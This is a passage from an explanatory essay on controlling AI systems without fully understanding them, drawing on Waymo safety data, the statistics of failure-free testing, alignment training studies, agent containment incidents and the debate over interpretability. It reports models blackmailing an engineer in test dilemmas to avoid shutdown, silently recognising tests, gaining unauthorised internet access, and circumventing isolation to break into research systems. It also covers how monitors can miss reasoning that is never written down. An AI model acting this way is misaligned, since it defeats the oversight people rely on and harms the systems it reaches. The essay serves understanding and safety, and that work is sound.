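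Researchers can recover some of the missing understanding. While a language model works, its internal state is a long list of numbers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model. One copy describes the list in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have preserved much of the information. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped Anthropic find cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. AI agents investigating a deliberately flawed model also did better with this tool, which was not true of most interpretability tools in the earlier auditing experiments. However, the training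 rewards descriptions that help the second copy rebuild the list, whether or not they are true, so any one of them may be wrong.

### Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Trained networks do much of the work of recognising what is around the car and deciding how to move. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Waymo's published safety data give rates of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. The cars had about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have had nearly sixty over the same distance.

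Police never hear about roughly a third of human drivers' injury crashes, but Waymo has to report all of its own, so the company raises the human rate in its comparison to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74 per cent. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the districts where its cars drive most.

An outside study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than people. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The size of the benefit is less certain, because the Institute and Waymo disagree about where the cars do best. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports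 that the Institute found reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in San Francisco. Waymo's figures for injury crashes are 71 per cent in Phoenix and 90 per cent in San Francisco. The reductions depend heavily on the human drivers used for comparison. In Waymo's data, its own cars have similar injury rates in the two cities, but the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco.

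On city streets, Waymo keeps injuries well below the level for human drivers, using networks that nobody fully understands. People do understand other parts of the system. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, and Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that remote staff help when a car has trouble.

Waymo's cars have done less well on freeways. The company began offering freeway trips to passengers in California in November 2025. After its cars drove into construction zones in May 2026, it paused freeway rides, made changes, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Six days later California barred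 Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company paused freeway rides everywhere else.

Waymo says these incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so crash statistics leave them out, although a car among road workers could easily have killed someone. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, so it can't be used to compare the cars with human drivers there. A fault in shared software can also make many cars repeat the same mistake, which human drivers usually don't do.

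Without needing to find the cause of the fault, the regulator took the cars out of the conditions in which they had failed. It left them on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. Keeping Thompson's evolved circuit between 26 and 36 °C would be the same kind of restriction. Before its cars can return to the excluded conditions, Waymo has to show that they can recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles, which is harder. Its previous repair did not achieve this, although the rides had resumed.

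### What a record without failures can establish

If a system fails at random, on average once every *N* hours, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−*t*/*N*). When *t* is 3*N*, this is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. So after 3*N* hours without a failure, one can be 95 per cent confident that the system fails less often than once every *N* hours, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

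| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one machine | Time for 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 18 minutes |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to be about as rare as the bottom row specifies. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA pointed out in 1993 that nobody can establish such a rate for software by testing alone. One failure during the trial would raise the testing required from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

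The same arithmetic limits what Waymo's record can establish. Injury crashes are common enough for 271 million miles to give a fairly precise rate, but deaths are much rarer. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car over that distance, we could say with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate was below about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven, so a record with no deaths would barely show that Waymo's cars were better than average at avoiding them.

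The rule also assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Reimer argues that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles from two years ago may be poor evidence about today's cars. Applied strictly, the rule would require restarting the count of miles after every update. Even a large number of miles in Phoenix is little evidence of how the cars would drive in snow, which Waymo says its present cities hardly ever get.

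Engineers can often establish a very low failure rate without hundreds of thousands of years of testing if they understand a modest amount about how the system is put together. Suppose a controller fails once in 10,000 hours, and a separate safety device fails to respond once in 100,000 times. If the two fail independently, both will fail together only once in a billion hours. Testing the controller takes 30,000 failure-free hours, and testing the device takes 300,000 trials, which a laboratory could manage. These tests do not establish that the failures are independent, so someone also has to know that the two parts do not share a power supply, a sensor or a mechanic, as the three engines of the Lockheed airliner did.

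### An argument that tests can never be enough

Failure rates make sense for systems that fail at random. A system that behaves well because it is in a test is a different problem, and some people conclude from it that testing AI is hopeless. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an essay by the philosopher Marcus Arvan, argues that nobody can establish that a language model is aligned, meaning that human values guide its behaviour. His argument goes roughly as follows:

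1. People can put a model into an effectively infinite number of situations, and researchers can test only a tiny share of them.
2. Whatever the tests find, infinitely many rules fit the results. A model might have learned to tell people the truth, or to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026 and then lie.
3. No evidence from before that moment can distinguish the two rules.
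4. Researchers will therefore find out that a model is misaligned only after it has done harm.

No model had taken power by that date, but the example can use a later one. The third step is correct if researchers treat the model as a black box. Gumbau Mezquita's inspectors had the same difficulty with a program that passed every test and then misbehaved on the next input.

But the same argument would apply to a bridge. All the evidence so far fits both the rule that the bridge will stand and the rule that it will stand until next Tuesday and then fall. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point about emeralds, which might be green until some date and blue after it. Engineers can ignore the strange rule about the bridge without testing it on every future date because they know something about steel, including that its strength does not depend on the date itself.

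A language model gives more cause for concern than a bridge because it may be able to tell what day it is, what powers it has and whether it is being tested. The unspoken beliefs that Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.6 are evidence of this. Arvan is therefore right that good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about a model that recognises tests. But he also treats hidden misalignment as probable because infinitely many misaligned rules fit the evidence. This doesn't follow, because the number of possibilities does not determine how probable they are. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of measured points, yet a physicist who has measured the first half of a stone's fall can usually predict the second half.

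The important question is which rules training tends to produce. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values if each is first trained on documents about a different set of intended values. This supports Arvan, since the same lessons can lead to different rules. But the researchers caused the difference deliberately, so they could influence how a model extended its training to new cases, at least in those experiments.

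Arvan also doubts that looking inside a model can help. It can help with a simple program, whose code people can read, but nobody can yet read a large network this way. He thinks people can get adequate behaviour from AI only as they get it from one another, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. This remedy does not depend on reading the network, and it would be a form of control over systems that nobody has proved to be aligned.

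### Training that carries over and training that does not

Developers control language models mainly by training them, and they need the effects to last in situations that the training left out. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of doing this at Anthropic. Their main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma in which it could pursue its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on several sets of examples and measured how often it did the wrong thing. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

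| Extra training | Size in tokens | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also gives its ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last set of examples was the least like the test, because a person faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. In the test, the model faced the dilemma itself and could act on it. Yet training on these examples worked as well as 28 times as much training on examples that imitated the test. The model also did better on an automated assessment that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour.

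Training on imitations of the test lowered the score on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky because developers lose a warning sign while the model hardly improves. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model trained on such imitations, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. People who think of neural networks as complex adaptive systems expect unwanted effects of this kind.

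Kutasov and colleagues think the reasons in the examples matter more than the actions. An AI model had rewritten the advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of wrong actions was 19 per cent instead of about 1. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behaved well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

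The researchers got these results without knowing which of the model's numbers had to change. They chose the lessons, measured the behaviour and tried again, which is feedback control. But they do not fully understand why several of the methods work, which they acknowledge limits how well they can predict the effects in new settings. They also cannot rule out that Claude would do serious harm in situations their tests do not cover.

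An AI system can now do some of this trial and error itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude propose and test training methods for ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced each fault, and the improvement carried over to tests the agents had not trained against and to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The approach worked because each fault already had a test to score the results, so it is much less help with a fault that nobody has thought of or knows how to measure.

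In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This assessment is less optimistic than that of Kutasov and colleagues, but compatible with it. They had found that some training carried over to some tests, mostly in experiments with older models, while Lindsey was describing how such efforts usually turn out. Together, the two accounts suggest that developers can make a model behave better in many situations but cannot yet predict where the improvement will stop.

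### Agents that got past their limits

Several incidents in 2026 involved agents that could act on the internet. That summer, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately run without some of their usual safeguards, and that a misconfigured contractor test environment let them reach the internet. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

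The mistake in the setup was small and easy to understand, like the causes of the Therac-25 and Ariane 5 accidents. If the boundary had held, the faults in the models would have done no damage outside it.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a more worrying incident, in which models circumvented the controls meant to isolate them during internal security tests. They then broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. Designers of a boundary around a capable agent have to anticipate much more than designers of a fuse, because the agent, unlike an electric current, can look for another way round. They still do not need to understand the agent's inner workings, but they do need to know the boundary thoroughly and have a realistic idea of what the agent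 can do.

In October, Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It gives examples of Claude doing things nobody intended, both in tests and in the company's own use of the model.

These reports show that training had not made the models reliably respect limits, and that some of the barriers around them were weaker than the developers thought. They do not establish how often agents misbehave, since companies describe the failures and not the vast number of uneventful tasks. They also do not show that the failures occurred because the models were hard to understand.

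### Stopping a model in time

Laboratories have responded partly by improving their ability to stop a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes layers of protection that change as a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. During research, the company keeps models in isolated environments. When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely.

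OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a research model is producing output. The system halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also stops the models' output if it breaks down, just as a truck's air brakes come on when the air pressure fails.

Stopping a model does not require understanding it, just as a person can unplug a television without knowing how it works. But in 35 seconds, an agent that issues a command every two seconds could issue 17 more, and a thousand such agents could issue about 17,000. The 35 seconds also begin only with the decision to intervene, so if monitors take an hour to notice a problem, the model has an hour and 35 seconds to act. Halting its output also does not recall data it has already sent or stop a program it has already started on someone else's computer. A faster switch therefore solves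 only part of Wiener's problem of machines that finish before their operators can react.

Control also depends on detection, and developers often monitor a model by reading its outputs and the reasoning it writes down as it works. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found a recent model's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. As models get better at working without written reasoning, monitors that only read text may miss more. Better detection may then require looking inside the model, which would make some understanding of it more valuable for control.

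OpenAI also wants developers to document a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, before they continue training a frontier model by trial and error. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes such arguments, which other dangerous industries already use, as a goal to work towards. OpenAI doubts that they can easily be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. It thus accepts that complexity makes it harder to justify confidence in a system, even for people who can switch it off.

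### Whether understanding has to come first

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people need to understand AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that developers who cannot see what causes a model's behaviour have trouble predicting its faults or ruling them out, and that a deceptive model might hide its faults from anyone who only watches what it does. He compared the tool he wanted to a brain scan and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most of a model's problems by 2027.

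Amodei's goal was more understanding than anyone had, but well short of full understanding. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without being able to explain how the patient thinks. Amodei's essay therefore supports the claim that people need to be able to find dangerous faults inside a powerful model, which is weaker than the necessity claim.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubted in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that examining a model's internals could detect deception reliably enough. He argued that current tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and that failing to find deception does not prove there is none. He did not think watching behaviour would be reliable enough either. He recommended using both, along with other safeguards, so that one method might catch what another missed.

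The benefit of combining two methods of checking a model depends on whether they miss the same dangerous models. Suppose that inspecting a model's interior and testing its behaviour each miss 20 per cent of dangerous models. If the failures are independent, 4 per cent will get past both methods, but if both miss the same models, 20 per cent will. Developers would need to know something about why each method fails before they could tell which case applied.

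By December 2025 Nanda's team had accordingly moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards solving particular safety problems, with experiments to measure progress. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Nanda and seven colleagues report this change, gives the example of Lindsey's team, which altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals to make the model less aware that it was being tested, so that its behaviour in tests would be a better guide to its behaviour in use. The researchers had to find the relevant signals, but they did not have to explain the rest of the network. This also partly answers Arvan, because it makes the model less able to treat tests as a special case.

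Anthropic's interpretability team later moved in the same direction. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has prioritised work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring and finding the causes of bad behaviour. The team still values understanding. Its reasons for the change include the recent incidents and the declining value of written reasoning, both of which make people want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Two leading teams now treat partial understanding as a practical tool for control, without waiting for full understanding.

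Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, want more of the control to be outside the model. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that a model often lacks the information to determine whether its work will do harm. A marketing department and a fraudster may both request a persuasive email, and the text may be the same in both cases. Even a perfectly understood model would lack the information to refuse only the harmful requests. Email filters, banks and the police are better placed to stop the fraud. They therefore favour limits on what AI systems may do, monitoring, audits, and resilience, which is society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them.

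California took this approach with Waymo. The state noticed a danger, restricted the cars and demanded evidence of improvement, all without examining any neural network. This took six days, which was quick enough because few cars were affected and the failures did no damage. An agent that breaks into computers may do most of its harm within minutes. Institutions can prepare by making computers more secure, but they have to do so before they know exactly what the next agent will be able to do.

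Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt, as they did to electricity. Amodei expects them to have much less time, and he worries about failures from which people could not recover. This difference explains much of the disagreement about interpretability. If people can recover from failures, they can learn from them and improve their control, as airlines have done. If they might not recover from the first serious failure, somebody has to recognise a dangerous model before it acts, and good test results may not be enough to identify one.
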